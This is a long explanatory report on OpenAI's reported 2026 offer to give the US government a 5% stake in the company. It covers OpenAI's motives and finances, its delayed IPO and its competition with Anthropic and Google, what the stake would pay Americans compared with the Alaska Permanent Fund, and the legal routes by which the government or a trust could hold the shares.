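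Altman has not cleared the matter up. In the CNBC interview, he said that reports about the 5% stake contained "a lot of inaccuracies". Smillie's article does not specify which details were wrong, so he could have meant the percentage, the terms, the motive or something minor.

The evidence therefore supports a looser connection than the claim that OpenAI offered shares in return for the release of GPT-5.6. OpenAI wanted good relations with an administration that had begun to influence when it could sell its products, and a gift of shares might help, as Reuters suggested in a dispatch that CTV News carried. That motive probably predates GPT-5.6. According to The Next Web, in the weeks before NOTUS's story Altman was in Washington talking to officials about equity and urging Congress to fund AI testing instead of requiring government approval of models. None of the published accounts of Altman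 and Lutnick's June 24 conversation mentions shares. A report that either man brought up the stake would make a bargain much more plausible.

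## What did the planned stock listings and competition have to do with it?

OpenAI had reasons unrelated to GPT-5.6 to want good relations with Washington. In the summer of 2026 it was preparing to sell shares to the public, its losses were growing, and Anthropic was overtaking it in revenue. Outlook Business' *OpenAI Discusses Giving Trump Administration 5% Ownership Stake in Company* discusses the offer alongside the planned listing and Wall Street's doubts about the cost of AI, but no source reports that the listing prompted the offer. Altman had pitched a stake to Trump in early 2025, months before he first spoke publicly about an IPO. The listing and the competition are more useful for explaining why he wanted every lab to contribute, and why a company might prefer to give shares away while it is still private.

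### OpenAI's finances in mid-2026

OpenAI raised $122 billion in its March funding round, which valued the company at $852 billion. According to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Valued at $852 Billion After Mega $122 Billion Round* (2026), Amazon agreed to invest $50 billion of that, but $35 billion depended on OpenAI going public or reaching a technological milestone. A listing could therefore release Amazon's $35 billion, in addition to any money OpenAI raised by selling shares to the public.

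On June 8, OpenAI announced that it had filed confidentially for an IPO, which lets regulators review a draft prospectus before investors see it. Fortune's *‘We expect it to leak so we’re just announcing it’* (2026), an Associated Press story, quotes OpenAI's warning that a listing might take a while because some of its plans were "likely easier as a private company". Nate Elliott, an analyst at Emarketer, thought the filing came at a "precarious moment", with ChatGPT losing its early lead to Google and Anthropic, and said OpenAI had few other ways to raise the capital it needed.

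OpenAI needed a lot of money. Zitron (2026), in *OpenAI Losses Increased Nearly 8X in 2025, With Spending Hitting $34 Billion*, reported figures from the company's audited accounts, which the Financial Times verified. In 2025 OpenAI took in $13.07 billion and spent $34 billion, an operating loss of about $20.9 billion. Its net loss was $38.5 billion, mostly because that year's restructuring changed the accounting value of investors' convertible interests and warrants (rights to obtain shares). Those changes used no cash, so the operating loss is a better guide to what the business costs to run.

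OpenAI had greatly underestimated its losses. Lichtenberg cites internal documents that projected a loss of $14 billion for 2026 and $44 billion for 2023 through 2029. But the operating loss was $9.3 billion in the first quarter of 2026 and $12.3 billion in the second, according to CBINEWS's *OpenAI二季度营收增长18%，但亏损加剧* (2026), a Chinese summary of Wall Street Journal reporting. Adding the operating losses for 2024 and 2025 brings the total to about $51 billion, already more than the forecast for all seven years. The comparison is rough, since the operating losses include staff pay in shares and the forecasts may not.

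### The state inquiry and worry about jobs

Four days after OpenAI announced its filing, news broke that state attorneys general were investigating the company. The Next Web's *OpenAI is under investigation by 42 state attorneys general* (2026) reports that New York had subpoenaed OpenAI for records on advertising, user data, minors and internal policies. OpenAI said it was cooperating and took the concerns seriously, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Probed by Coalition of State Attorneys General* (2026). ABA Journal's *State attorneys general open investigation into OpenAI, company says* reports that Florida had already sued the company and Altman, alleging that they marketed ChatGPT to children while hiding serious risks.

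An inquiry on this scale is awkward for a company about to write a prospectus, because investors will want to know how much it might cost. But a federal stake would have done little about the inquiry, because state attorneys general do not answer to the president and the fund's managers could not make them drop it.

The offer was better suited to public worry about jobs. A Reuters report carried by CTV News connected it to a growing backlash over layoffs and other economic upheaval. By early June technology companies had cut more than 142,000 jobs in 2026, Lichtenberg reports, and employment among software developers aged 22 to 25 had fallen about 20% from its 2024 peak. AI did not necessarily cause all of this. Palantir's Alex Karp complained that companies were blaming AI for layoffs they would have made anyway, because investors rewarded that explanation.

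The Quinnipiac poll that NOTUS cited in June only partly measures that worry, because it covered AI's effect on people's daily lives, not whether they feared for their jobs.

### How Anthropic and Google compared

Anthropic raised $30 billion in February at a valuation of $380 billion, according to Neowin's *OpenAI becomes a $852 billion giant with record-breaking $122B funding round* (2026). That was less than half of OpenAI's valuation a month later, but it was soon out of date. By May, Anthropic's annualized revenue, meaning its recent sales projected over a full year, was close to $47 billion.

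*OpenAI falls further behind Anthropic, with disappointing revenue growth and mounting losses* (Wheatley, 2026) reports that OpenAI's second-quarter revenue was $6.7 billion, up 18% from the previous quarter. Anthropic had revenue of $11.6 billion and made a small operating profit for the first time. These figures came out in August, after the Financial Times's story, but Altman would have had a good idea of his own company's sales by early July, and Anthropic's rapid growth was already public.

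OpenAI had still raised more money than Anthropic. *Silicon Valley’s big money is about to get a lot bigger*, a New York Times article carried by The Philadelphia Inquirer in September, put OpenAI's total at more than $180 billion from roughly 230 investors and Anthropic's at more than $130 billion from roughly 300. But by then Anthropic could cover its running costs from sales, at least for a quarter, and OpenAI could not.

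Google was in a different position from either. Its parent company, Alphabet, earned more than $400 billion in revenue in 2025, and its stock market value passed $4 trillion in January 2026. AI was expensive even for Alphabet. Alphabet's free cash flow for the second quarter was minus $5.9 billion, meaning it spent more on operations and investment than it took in, according to a July headline on a Chinese financial news page, 每经网's *OpenAI二季度营收67亿美元，环比增长18%但亏损扩大* (2026). But Alphabet had a profitable advertising business and could borrow against it. Of the three companies, OpenAI depended most on persuading investors to keep buying its shares.

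### Why OpenAI would want every lab to contribute

OpenAI has not publicly explained why it wanted the other labs to join, but it may have had financial reasons. If only OpenAI gave 5%, its investors and employees would bear a cost that Anthropic's would not. AI labs pay their staff partly in shares, so OpenAI's job offers would become slightly less valuable relative to Anthropic's. OpenAI could issue extra shares to make up the difference, but that would dilute its investors further. If every lab gave 5%, the offers would compare as they did before.

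The disadvantage to a company that gave away 5% of itself alone is easy to exaggerate. In the autumn of 2026, OpenAI lowered the valuation it was seeking from $1.4 trillion to $1.25 trillion because investors were not interested enough at the higher price. That cut of about 11% cost its owners, on paper, about twice as much as giving away 5% would have.

Wider participation would also have made the fund a better investment. OpenAI was losing ground in July 2026, and a fund that held only its shares would have depended on that one company. Shares in all the leading labs would have let the fund gain no matter which lab did best.

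On the other hand, a company that gave a stake alone might win government favor that its competitors lacked. David Sherman, a strategist at the cloud computing network io.net, told Axios that a stake would hurt competition by giving "one AI company a government stamp of approval". But Altman invited his competitors to make the same gift, which would have been odd if his main aim was to gain an advantage over them. The invitation fits better with a wish to ease political tensions around the whole industry without putting his own shareholders at a disadvantage.

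Many of those shareholders had little reason to care about the disadvantage because they had invested in both OpenAI and Anthropic. The Philadelphia Inquirer cites a count of at least 95 such investors by PitchBook, which tracks private investment. An investor with $1 billion in each company would lose $50 million if only OpenAI gave up 5% and $100 million if both did, so keeping the two level would not benefit that investor. It matters to people whose wealth is mostly in one lab, such as founders and employees.

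An equal sacrifice is harder to achieve with a company like Alphabet, because AI is only part of its business. At a value of $4 trillion, 5% of Alphabet would be worth $200 billion, nearly five times the value of OpenAI's gift at its March valuation. Suppose, for illustration, that AI accounts for a quarter of Alphabet's value. Then 5% of the company would be equivalent to 20% of its AI business. If Alphabet instead gave only 5% of the AI business, its shareholders would lose 1.25% of their holdings while OpenAI's lost 5%.

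SpaceX, which owns xAI, went public in June at a valuation of $1.7 trillion, so a 5% stake would be worth $85 billion. Most of that value would come from its rocket and satellite businesses. xAI had revenue of only $3.2 billion in 2025 and an operating loss of $6.4 billion.

A young startup could give away 5% of its shares easily in the short term, because it would need no cash and the shares would still be cheap. But its founders would be giving up part of their only business before they knew whether it would be worth anything, and they would have less left to sell in later funding rounds if they wanted to keep control. A flat percentage is simple to announce, but it works best among companies that resemble OpenAI, which in July 2026 meant mainly Anthropic.

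### Why a gift is easier before a listing

While OpenAI is unlisted, Altman can negotiate a gift of shares privately with the board, the OpenAI Foundation and the largest investors. OpenAI has 230 investors, but the largest matter most, and some of them regularly supply the company. The exact consents he would need depend on OpenAI's charter and its agreements with investors.

A listed company would have to disclose a gift of this size, and its directors would have to explain publicly why giving away tens of billions of dollars' worth of stock was good for the company. The share price would probably fall. Shareholders who objected could sue the directors or try to vote them out, but they might not get a vote on the gift itself, since American stock exchanges generally require one only when a company issues 20% or more of its shares at a discount.

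The timing also affects who pays. If OpenAI completes the gift before the IPO, buyers will see it in the prospectus and pay less for their shares, so the cost falls on the earlier owners. If the gift comes as a surprise after the listing, the new shareholders lose too. If the proposal is still unsettled at the listing, buyers have to guess whether the company will give up 5%, nothing, or the 50% that Sanders wanted. Giving up 5% breaks even if it lowers the chance of losing 50% by ten percentage points, but few investors can have thought Sanders's bill had even a 10% chance of passing.

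It is doubtful that any of this weighed much on Altman in July, because OpenAI was in less of a hurry to list by then. In January it was reportedly racing to list in the fourth quarter, ahead of Anthropic (Nolan, 2026, *A reported OpenAI IPO later this year may test investor tolerance*). On June 26, six days before the Financial Times's story, Bloomberg reported that OpenAI might wait until 2027. Altman had rejected an earlier listing at a lower price and was holding out for a valuation of $1 trillion, according to *OpenAI may delay its IPO to 2027 to chase $1tn* (Dina, 2026). The company had set no date and had not begun meeting investors. Shares in SoftBank, one of its largest backers, fell as much as 13% on news of the possible delay.

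OpenAI never said which things it thought would be easier as a private company. Giving away shares may have been one of them, but heavy spending is at least as likely. Nolan points out that a public OpenAI would have to reveal much more about its finances and face questions about its results every quarter. Google, Meta and SpaceX were already public when the story appeared, so among the companies that might contribute, only OpenAI and Anthropic could have acted before going public.

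### What investors and OpenAI made of it

Investors who spoke to Axios called the idea a "PR stunt". They thought OpenAI wanted to make it seem as if the public could profit from the AI boom just as the technology was threatening people's jobs. The investor in both OpenAI and Anthropic who described it as a "political move" also doubted that it would produce a real shared benefit. The gift would have come at these investors' expense, which gives them a reason to criticize it. Even so, it is fair to ask whether a 5% stake would do much for the public.

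Lichtenberg made a harsher criticism in June, when the discussion was about government stakes in general. He wrote that a stake in companies that burn tens of billions of dollars a year is "a bailout in a blazer". That would be a good objection to the government buying shares with public money, but it applies less well to a donation, since the company receives no money.

OpenAI presents the stake as a way to share AI's gains. Altman told officials that a financial interest in the company was the best way to give the public some of the upside, according to Financial Times sources cited by The Next Web. On the day OpenAI announced its IPO filing, he wrote in a statement that everyone should have a chance at "a meaningful share in the prosperity AI creates".

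The company had used similar language in March about selling shares to individual investors. Axios' *OpenAI opens the door to individual investors* (2026) reports that it sold about $3 billion of shares to individual clients of three large banks, and that ARK Invest would include OpenAI's stock in several funds that anyone can buy. Sarah Friar, the chief financial officer, described this as giving people access to "the economic upside". But those people had to pay for it, and private sales through banks are generally open only to the wealthy. A public fund would also reach people with no money to invest.

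Altman had been arguing for shared ownership since 2017, long before OpenAI had an IPO to protect, so the idea probably didn't begin as a stunt. The investors' argument about the timing is stronger. By the summer of 2026 the company had many reasons to want goodwill, and a proposal its chief executive already believed in was a convenient way to seek it.

### OpenAI's listing plans by December 2026

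OpenAI kept putting off its IPO. In August Friar told staff that the company would list in 2027, or sooner if growth held up, according to *OpenAI will go public in 2027, or sooner, its CFO says* (Dina, 2026). In September the company turned to private investors instead. *OpenAI eyes a private round at a $1.5tn valuation* (Dina, 2026) reported that they offered a valuation of $1.2 trillion, while OpenAI thought it was worth $1.5 trillion.

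OpenAI raised the money slowly. It first sought $30 billion at a valuation of at least $1.4 trillion, then lowered its target to as much as $20 billion at $1.25 trillion. *OpenAI Just Raised $11 Billion at a $1.25 Trillion Valuation* (Ehsan, 2026) reported the first installment on November 7. One financial adviser told the Financial Times that no wealthy client had shown interest, according to *OpenAI Struggles to Close $20 Billion Funding Round as Investors Balk* (Faisal, 2026). Even so, the new valuation was almost 50% higher than the one in March and well above the $1 trillion that Altman had reportedly been waiting for.

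Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, said on November 4 that the company expected to be ready for an IPO in 2027 (Kitson, *OpenAI expects to be ready for an IPO in 2027*, 2026). By December 1, the expected date was the first half of 2027 (EconoTimes, *OpenAI Delays IPO to First Half of 2027 as Fundraising Continues*, 2026).

OpenAI's revenue had meanwhile stopped growing, at least for the moment. *OpenAI's revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating after GPT-6.2's disappointing debut* (Forlini, 2026) cites a Wall Street Journal report that annualized revenue was about $50 billion at the end of November, the same as two months earlier and some 20% below the company's target. *OpenAI's Revenue Is Flattening Out Right When It Desperately Needs Growth* (Landymore, 2026) puts the third-quarter operating loss at $13.5 billion. Anthropic's revenue in that quarter was about $17 billion, 1.7 times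 OpenAI's, according to *OpenAI被困在增长里* (虎嗅网, 2026), a Chinese business analysis.

OpenAI could still afford to wait. It expected to use up $45 billion in cash in 2026 and another $40 billion in 2027, but a person familiar with its finances told Forlini that it had $130 billion on its balance sheet. If most of that is cash, it would last about three years at the current rate. Anthropic went public in November, so OpenAI was the only company in the reported plan that could still give away its shares before listing them.

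## How much would a 5% stake be worth to the public?

At OpenAI's March 2026 valuation of $852 billion, a 5% stake would be worth $42.6 billion. That is about $125 for each of the nearly 342 million people living in the United States in 2025 (Schneider, 2026, *Trump's immigration crackdown led to drop in US growth rate last year*). If the fund paid out 4.5% of its value every year, it would distribute $1.9 billion, or $5.61 per person.

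Excluding residents who are not citizens would raise everyone else's payment by less than a dollar. If the shares went into Trump accounts instead, as Bessent wants, about 73 million children would each get a one-time grant of roughly $580 in shares.

According to EconoTimes, OpenAI was still seeking a $1.25 trillion valuation on December 1. At that valuation, a 5% stake would be worth $62.5 billion, or $183 per person, and each person's yearly payment would be $8.22.

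In June, Axios argued that even small stakes could matter to the federal government, citing the example of 2% of a $3 trillion company, which is $60 billion. But the government spends around $7 trillion a year, so $60 billion would cover about three days of spending.

### Why even $6 a year would be hard to pay

The fund could raise cash only from dividends or share sales, and OpenAI is unlikely to pay dividends soon. It is still losing money, and it has promised to spend more than $665 billion on chips and data centers, according to a report by The Information cited in Deutscher's *OpenAI reportedly raises $11B in new funding at $1.25T valuation* (2026). For a 5% owner to receive $1.9 billion in dividends, OpenAI would have to pay shareholders $38 billion in total, about three-quarters of its annualized revenue.

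Anthropic is much closer than OpenAI to making a profit. Radar Digital's *OpenAI struggles to raise US$ 20 billion and postpones IPO* (2026) puts OpenAI's operating losses at nearly 24 times Anthropic's. But a company growing as fast as Anthropic would normally reinvest its profits rather than pay dividends. Alphabet and Meta do pay dividends, worth well under 1% of their share prices a year.

The fund would therefore have to sell shares to make its payments. While OpenAI is unlisted, the fund would have to find private buyers, and private companies usually restrict such sales. Selling would be easier after a listing, although early shareholders often have to wait some months first.

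Selling shares also shrinks the stake. A fund that began with 5% of OpenAI and sold 4.5% of its holding every year would own about 3.2% of the company after ten years and 2.5% after fifteen. The share price would have to rise 4.7% a year to keep the fund's value level, before inflation.

The $42.6 billion is also based on the price investors paid for a small part of the company in a funding round, applied to all the other shares. No one has offered to buy the 5% stake at that price. Investors in funding rounds often get rights that ordinary shares lack, such as being repaid first if the company is sold. If OpenAI gave the fund ordinary shares, the stake could be worth less than $42.6 billion.

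### What the gift would cost the other owners

Suppose OpenAI has 100 shares and issues new ones to give the fund 5%. It would have to issue about 5.26 shares (100 × 5/95), because new shares also raise the total. Five new shares would be only 4.76% of 105, while 5.26 would be 5% of 105.26. The OpenAI Foundation's 26 shares would then fall from 26% of the company to 24.7%.

OpenAI would get no money for these shares, so the company should still be worth $852 billion, and each existing share should lose 5% of its value. The OpenAI Foundation would bear about $11 billion of the $42.6 billion cost. As a nonprofit, it is already supposed to use its wealth for the public's benefit. About a quarter of the gift would therefore move wealth from a charity to a public fund, so the public would gain less than the full $42.6 billion.

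The result also depends on whether OpenAI counts only issued shares or fully diluted shares. The fully diluted count adds the shares that people could get by using options and similar rights, and technology companies grant a lot of options to their staff. If such rights made up a tenth of OpenAI's fully diluted shares, a fund with 5% of the issued shares would have only 4.5% once everyone had used them. It is not clear from the reported terms which count Altman had in mind.

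Later funding rounds would shrink the percentage further. The $122 billion that OpenAI raised in March was about 14% of its valuation, so if all of that money bought new shares, an earlier 5% stake would have become 4.3%. The stake would keep its dollar value if the new shares sold at a fair price, because the company receives cash for them, but the fund would be entitled to a smaller share of any future profit.

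The other owners could in theory recover what they gave up if the gift made OpenAI more valuable. If its total value rose by 5.3%, the remaining 95% would be worth as much as the whole company was before. Universal Asset Owners suggests that a public stake could help validate the high prices investors put on AI companies. Investors might pay more for a company they think the US government won't let fail, but nobody has published evidence that they would pay that much more.

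### If every leading company gave 5%

Altman wanted the other leading labs to contribute, and the size of the fund depends heavily on what "leading AI company" means. A narrow definition includes only companies whose main business is developing AI. In practice, these are OpenAI and Anthropic, since xAI has no share price of its own. Under a broad definition, the fund would receive 5% of any company that owns a leading lab, including its other businesses, such as advertising or rockets.

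Anthropic ended its first day on the stock market worth about $1.75 trillion, according to ABC News' *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* (2026), an Associated Press story that also puts SpaceX at about $1.95 trillion. Two weeks later Anthropic was worth nearly $2.2 trillion, according to ABC Bourse's *Anthropic s'envole de plus de 9%* (2026). Less recent figures are $4.34 trillion for Alphabet around July, from AlphaSense's *Largest Companies by Market Cap in 2026*, and $1.54 trillion for Meta around May, from TickerLeague's *Top Companies by Market Cap*.

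| | Value of company | 5% stake | Per American | Yearly payment at 4.5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | $1.25 trillion | $62.5 billion | $183 | $8 |
| Anthropic | $2.2 trillion | $110 billion | $322 | $14 |
| **AI developers only** | **$3.45 trillion** | **$172.5 billion** | **$504** | **$23** |
| Alphabet | $4.34 trillion | $217 billion | $635 | $29 |
| SpaceX | $1.95 trillion | $97.5 billion | $285 | $13 |
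| Meta | $1.54 trillion | $77 billion | $225 | $10 |
| **All five groups** | **$11.28 trillion** | **$564 billion** | **$1,649** | **$74** |

Under the broad reading, the fund would be more than three times as large, and Alphabet alone would contribute more than OpenAI and Anthropic together. A family of four would get about $300 a year. Adding Microsoft and Amazon, which also build their own models, would bring the fund to roughly $880 billion and the annual payment to about $116 per person.

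Alphabet's figure may be too high. The Associated Press listed Apple, Microsoft and Nvidia as the most valuable companies on November 19, with Nvidia third at $3.6 trillion. This suggests that Alphabet had fallen below $3.6 trillion, unless the list left it out. If Alphabet were worth $3.6 trillion, 5% of it would be worth $180 billion, and the payment from all five groups would be about $69 per person.

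### How the Alaska Permanent Fund works

Alaska owns much of the land its oil comes from and charges producers royalties, a share of what they extract. The state constitution requires at least 25% of royalties and similar mineral income to go into the Permanent Fund. This money becomes the fund's principal, which the legislature cannot spend. The fund's managers invest it around the world in stocks, bonds, property and private companies.

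The Alaska Permanent Fund's realized investment earnings go into a separate account, the Earnings Reserve, which the legislature can spend. Since 2018 a state law has limited the yearly withdrawal to about 5% of the fund's average value in the first five of the previous six financial years. Averaging keeps one good or bad year from upsetting the state budget. Because the fund has grown, its current value is higher than that average, so the withdrawal is less than 5% of the current value. *Alaska's Permanent Fund had a banner year* (Alaska News, 2026) reports that the state took $4.0 billion for the financial year that began in July 2026. That is about 4.4% of the fund, close to the 4.5% payout assumed above.

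Alaska News' *Permanent Fund sends $3.8 billion to the state* (2026) reports that the fund started with $734,000 and was worth $91.9 billion by mid-2026, after its investments returned 12.42% in a year. That year's transfer supplied about two-thirds of the state's unrestricted revenue, which lawmakers can spend as they like.

Residents get only a small part of the withdrawal directly. A formula used to determine the dividend, but since 2016 governors and legislators have set it through the state budget. It was $3,284 in 2022, including an energy payment, and $1,000 in 2025. For 2026 the legislature chose $1,000 plus $200 in energy relief for nearly 600,000 people, according to *Alaska to Pay Nearly 600,000 Residents $1,000 PFD Plus $200 Energy Relief* (2026). The $1,000 dividends cost about $600 million, or 15% of the $4.0 billion withdrawal. Most of the rest pays for public services.

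Alaskans argue about how much the state should save as well as how to spend the money. In the financial year to June 2026, the state's Permanent Fund earned $8.19 billion, and for the second year running the state moved none of the earnings into the principal to offset inflation, according to Alaska News' *The Permanent Fund earned $8.2 billion* (2026). A national fund would face similar pressure to spend now, even if its founders meant it to last.

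Alaska can pay a noticeable dividend because it has a large fund and few people. The Permanent Fund holds about $153,000 for each person who receives the dividend, more than 1,200 times the $125 per person that OpenAI's stake would have provided in July. In *How to make the most of this year's $1,200 Permanent Fund check*, White (2026) quotes a financial adviser in Anchorage who recommends spending a third of the check, saving a third and splurging with a third. Each third of Alaska's check is $400, while a third of OpenAI's dividend would be $1.87.

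A fund would need $7.6 trillion to pay every American $1,000 a year at 4.5%. That is slightly more than the $7 trillion that Sanders's office expected its 50% plan to raise, according to Tom's Hardware. For 5% stakes to be worth $7.6 trillion, the contributing companies would have to be worth $152 trillion, more than 13 times the combined value of all five groups in the table.

Alaska's fund also receives new royalties every year, while the national fund would apparently receive the reported 5% gift only once. After that, the national fund could grow only if its shares gained more value than it sold.

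### The risk of owning a few AI companies

The Alaska Permanent Fund can lose most of its investment in one company without much effect on the dividend. A fund that owned 5% of OpenAI and little else would have no such protection. Adding other AI companies would help, but less than adding the same number of unrelated companies, because AI companies' share prices tend to move together.

The standard formula for a portfolio's risk makes this clearer. Volatility is how widely an investment's yearly returns typically vary around their average, and correlation measures how closely two investments move together, from 0 for no connection to 1 for perfect agreement. If a fund has n equal holdings, each with volatility σ, and every pair has the same correlation ρ, then the whole fund's volatility is

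σ × √(1/n + (1 − 1/n) × ρ).

For illustration, assume that each AI company has a volatility of 50% and that the correlation between them is 0.6. A fund holding five of them would have a volatility of 41%, and one holding a thousand would still have 39%. If the correlation were 0.2, as it might be for businesses in different industries, a thousand holdings would bring volatility down to 22%. The fund would therefore reduce its risk more by buying shares in unrelated businesses than by persuading another AI lab to join.

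Recent share prices partly support the assumption of correlation. In October 2026, Meta's AI spending plans cut $124 billion from its value and pulled the Nasdaq down 2.6% (Ingham, 2026, *Meta loses $124bn in value as AI spending plans hit US tech*). A 5% stake in Meta would have lost $6.2 billion, more than three times what the OpenAI fund would pay out in a year. Meta's shares also rose 5.1% in one day in November (Lincoln, 2026, *Meta Platforms (NASDAQ:META) Shares Up 5.1%*), which would have added nearly $4 billion to the same stake.

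But AI stocks do not always move together. Between the summer and November 19, Microsoft's value rose by about a third while Nvidia's fell by about a quarter. OpenAI had to lower its target price in the same autumn that Anthropic's shares began to climb. Owning several labs would still do little to protect the public if investors lost faith in AI as a whole. Some of the companies also own shares in others. Alphabet has shares in Anthropic and SpaceX, so a fund with 5% of all three would hold some of the same assets twice.

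The table below gives the yearly payment per American if the companies' share prices fell by 90% or rose tenfold, assuming the fund still held its original 5%.

| Fund owns 5% of | After a 90% fall | At the starting price | After a tenfold rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, from $852 billion | $0.56 | $5.61 | $56 |
| OpenAI and Anthropic, from $3.45 trillion | $2.27 | $23 | $227 |
| All five groups, from $11.28 trillion | $7.42 | $74 | $742 |

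A tenfold rise would make OpenAI worth $8.5 trillion, compared with $5.1 trillion for Apple, the most valuable company in November 2026. Reaching that value in ten years would require growth of about 26% a year. OpenAI's investors would do extremely well, but each member of the public would get $56 a year. A tenfold rise in the value of all five groups is much harder to imagine, because together they would be worth about $113 trillion, more than three times what the US economy produces in a year.

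Government stakes can produce large gains. The government's Intel shares, for example, are already worth tens of billions of dollars, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Why Washington Is Considering a Stake in OpenAI*. But if OpenAI's valuation rose tenfold partly because it sold new shares to other investors, the value of the fund's stake would rise less than tenfold. Selling some of its own shares would also reduce the fund's gains.

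Alaska's averaging rule could force a fund like this to sell much of its stock after a crash. Suppose the fund held a steady $42.6 billion for five years and then lost 90%, leaving $4.26 billion. A payout of 4.5% of the pre-crash average would still be $1.9 billion, so the fund would have to sell 45% of its shares in one year at crash prices. It could avoid this by basing payments on its current value, but then the payments would also fall by 90%.

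### Could the stake make up for lost wages?

Americans earn roughly $13 trillion a year in wages and salaries. Economists at Goldman Sachs estimated in August 2025 that widespread use of AI would displace 6–7% of American workers, most of them temporarily. If those workers earned average pay, they would lose about $850 billion a year while they were out of work. A fund with 5% of all five groups would pay out $25 billion, or 3% of those lost wages. A fund with only OpenAI's shares would replace about 0.2%.

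In May 2025, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, made the much grimmer forecast that unemployment could reach 10–20% within one to five years. A rise from 4% to 20% would cost workers about $2.1 trillion a year in wages, and the larger fund would cover just over 1% of that. These comparisons also overstate how much the fund would help people who lose their jobs, because it would pay everyone equally. Someone who had lost a $60,000 job would receive the same $74 as someone who had kept theirs.

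Higher share prices would help the fund make up for lost wages, but only to a limited extent. Suppose every dollar workers lost became profit for the companies that contributed shares, and they paid all of it to their shareholders. The fund would still receive only five cents of each dollar, so replacing lost wages in full would require AI companies' profits to grow by 20 times as much as wages fell. In practice, the fund would receive less than that, because some of the savings would go to the businesses that use AI and some to their customers through lower prices.

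*OpenAI wants to give us 5% of its success* is therefore right that dividends from 5% of the industry would not replace wages at scale. It also objects that the plan would make people who lost their jobs depend on the success of the companies responsible. That objection is weaker, because a payment that grows as AI replaces more workers is roughly what you would want from insurance. But the insurance would be very small, and it would fail if an AI crash caused a recession, because the fund would lose value just as people lost their jobs.

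OpenAI did not present the fund as a replacement for wages, and its April paper also proposed tax changes to support existing public programs. Altman has long expected AI to make most goods cheaper, so a displaced worker might need less money. But prices would have to fall very far for $74 a year, let alone $6, to make much difference to someone without a job.

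## Who would hold the shares, and would Congress have to act?

Congress would have to pass a law for the plan the Financial Times described, in which the government would keep shares in AI companies and pay the returns to citizens. Federal departments can already accept gifts of shares, but only to pay down the national debt or to support their own work. OpenAI could give shares to a private trust without new legislation. Once OpenAI goes public, its shares could also fund Trump accounts, but the accounts would have to hold index funds instead of the shares themselves.

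| Holder | Who votes the shares | Who can sell them | Who gets the money | What a later president could change | Needs Congress? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Treasury or Commerce Department, under existing gift laws | The secretary | The secretary, who in some cases must sell | The government's creditors, or the department | Almost everything, by appointing a new secretary | No, but it could not pay citizens |
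| A new federal fund, such as Lutnick favored | Whoever the law names | The fund's managers, within legal limits | Citizens, if the law provides for it | Perhaps the managers, but not the law | Yes |
| Trump accounts, Bessent's preference | Managers of the index funds | The Treasury at first, then the fund managers | Children, once they are adults | Whether the Treasury accepts more gifts | Only if the accounts are to keep AI shares |
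| A trust outside government | The trustees | The trustees | Whoever the trust's founding document names | Very little | No |

### What Lutnick, Bessent and Altman had in mind

Semafor's *Trump advisers weigh structure of potential AI stakes* made the disagreement between Bessent and Lutnick public. It describes talks from before the government imposed export controls on Anthropic in June. The article says little about Lutnick's fund beyond calling it a type of sovereign wealth fund. Lutnick had also discussed a "national and economic security fund" to hold investments that Japan and South Korea had promised in trade deals. He may have wanted the AI shares to go there too, but Semafor does not report that he proposed it.

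Altman's original idea fell somewhere between the two men's preferences. A person familiar with the talks described it as a hybrid of the Alaska Permanent Fund and Trump accounts, according to Semafor's *Inside Altman's pitch on government AI stake*. A single fund could, for example, own the shares and pay its returns into individual accounts. Anthropic had mentioned both sovereign wealth funds and individual capital accounts in a June policy paper.

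The choice affects how much power the government would get. A single fund with 5% of every leading lab could vote all its shares the same way, while savings accounts that hold index funds would leave the voting to private fund managers. The choice also affects how easily citizens could see what they owned. In an op-ed for The Information, Scott Stanford complained that every proposal leaves the shares with the government and none explains how a person would ever "see a dollar from it". That is a fair criticism of Lutnick's version, but Bessent's would at least give each child an account with a balance.

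### Whose consent OpenAI would need

OpenAI's business is a Delaware public benefit corporation called OpenAI Group PBC. The OpenAI Foundation controls it mainly through the right to appoint and remove its directors, so its control does not depend on its 26% stake. At the end of 2025 the foundation's shares were worth about $140.2 billion, and it had rights to further shares worth $26.8 billion, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Foundation Held About $167 Billion in OpenAI Equity and Share Rights* (2026).

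The board of OpenAI Group would have to approve any new shares. If the company's charter did not allow for enough shares, shareholders would also have to vote to amend it. Large investors may have negotiated rights to block new shares, or to buy enough of them to keep their percentage stakes. In practice the foundation's consent matters most, because it can replace directors who disagree with it.

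Delaware law makes it awkward for a company to give away new shares, because it has to receive something for them, which can be cash, property or "any benefit to the corporation". Directors could argue that better relations with the federal government are such a benefit. But the more explicitly they argued this, the more the gift would look like payment for favorable treatment.

The directors could instead justify the shares as a donation. Delaware companies may give to public causes, and the courts ask whether a gift is reasonable. In *Theodora Holding Corp. v. Henderson* (1969), a Delaware court used the tax limit on corporate charitable deductions as a guide, though not as a binding rule. That limit is now 10% of taxable income. A company with OpenAI's losses would have little or no taxable income, so a gift of $42.6 billion would far exceed the limit.

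OpenAI's status as a public benefit corporation would help its directors justify giving shares to the fund. They must balance shareholders' financial interests against the company's public purpose and the interests of people its conduct affects. The law protects them if they are well informed, have no personal interest in the decision, and do not choose something that no sensible person would approve. They would still need to explain why the fund would benefit Americans, who are about 4% of the world's population, when OpenAI's stated mission is to make advanced AI benefit all of humanity.

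Few shareholders could sue over that balance while OpenAI is private. Delaware requires the plaintiffs to own at least 2% of the company together, a stake worth $17 billion at the March valuation. After a listing, $2 million in shares would be enough. This gives OpenAI another reason to make any gift before its IPO.

The foundation could also give away some of its own shares. But a charity has to use its assets for its charitable purpose. The attorneys general of Delaware and California, who negotiated conditions on the 2025 restructuring, could object if they thought the gift did not serve that purpose.

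### What a department could do with donated shares

The Treasury could accept the shares under either of two existing laws. One, the U.S. Code's *Accepting gifts* section, allows the Treasury secretary to accept "intangible personal property", which includes shares, on the condition that the government sells it and uses the proceeds to pay down the public debt.

The secretary would have to sell "on the best terms available". While OpenAI is unlisted, the secretary would need to find private buyers for about $42.6 billion in shares, and OpenAI had trouble raising $20 billion in the autumn of 2026. Even at full price, the sale would cover only about 0.1% of a national debt of roughly $40 trillion. The public would get no dividend and would no longer own any of OpenAI.

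The U.S. Code's *General authority of the Secretary* section is more flexible. It allows the Treasury secretary to hold donated property without selling it and requires the department to follow the donor's terms as closely as possible. But the gift has to help with "the work of the Department of the Treasury." The code's *Acceptance of gifts and bequests for purposes of the Department* section gives Lutnick a similar power to accept gifts for the Commerce Department's work.

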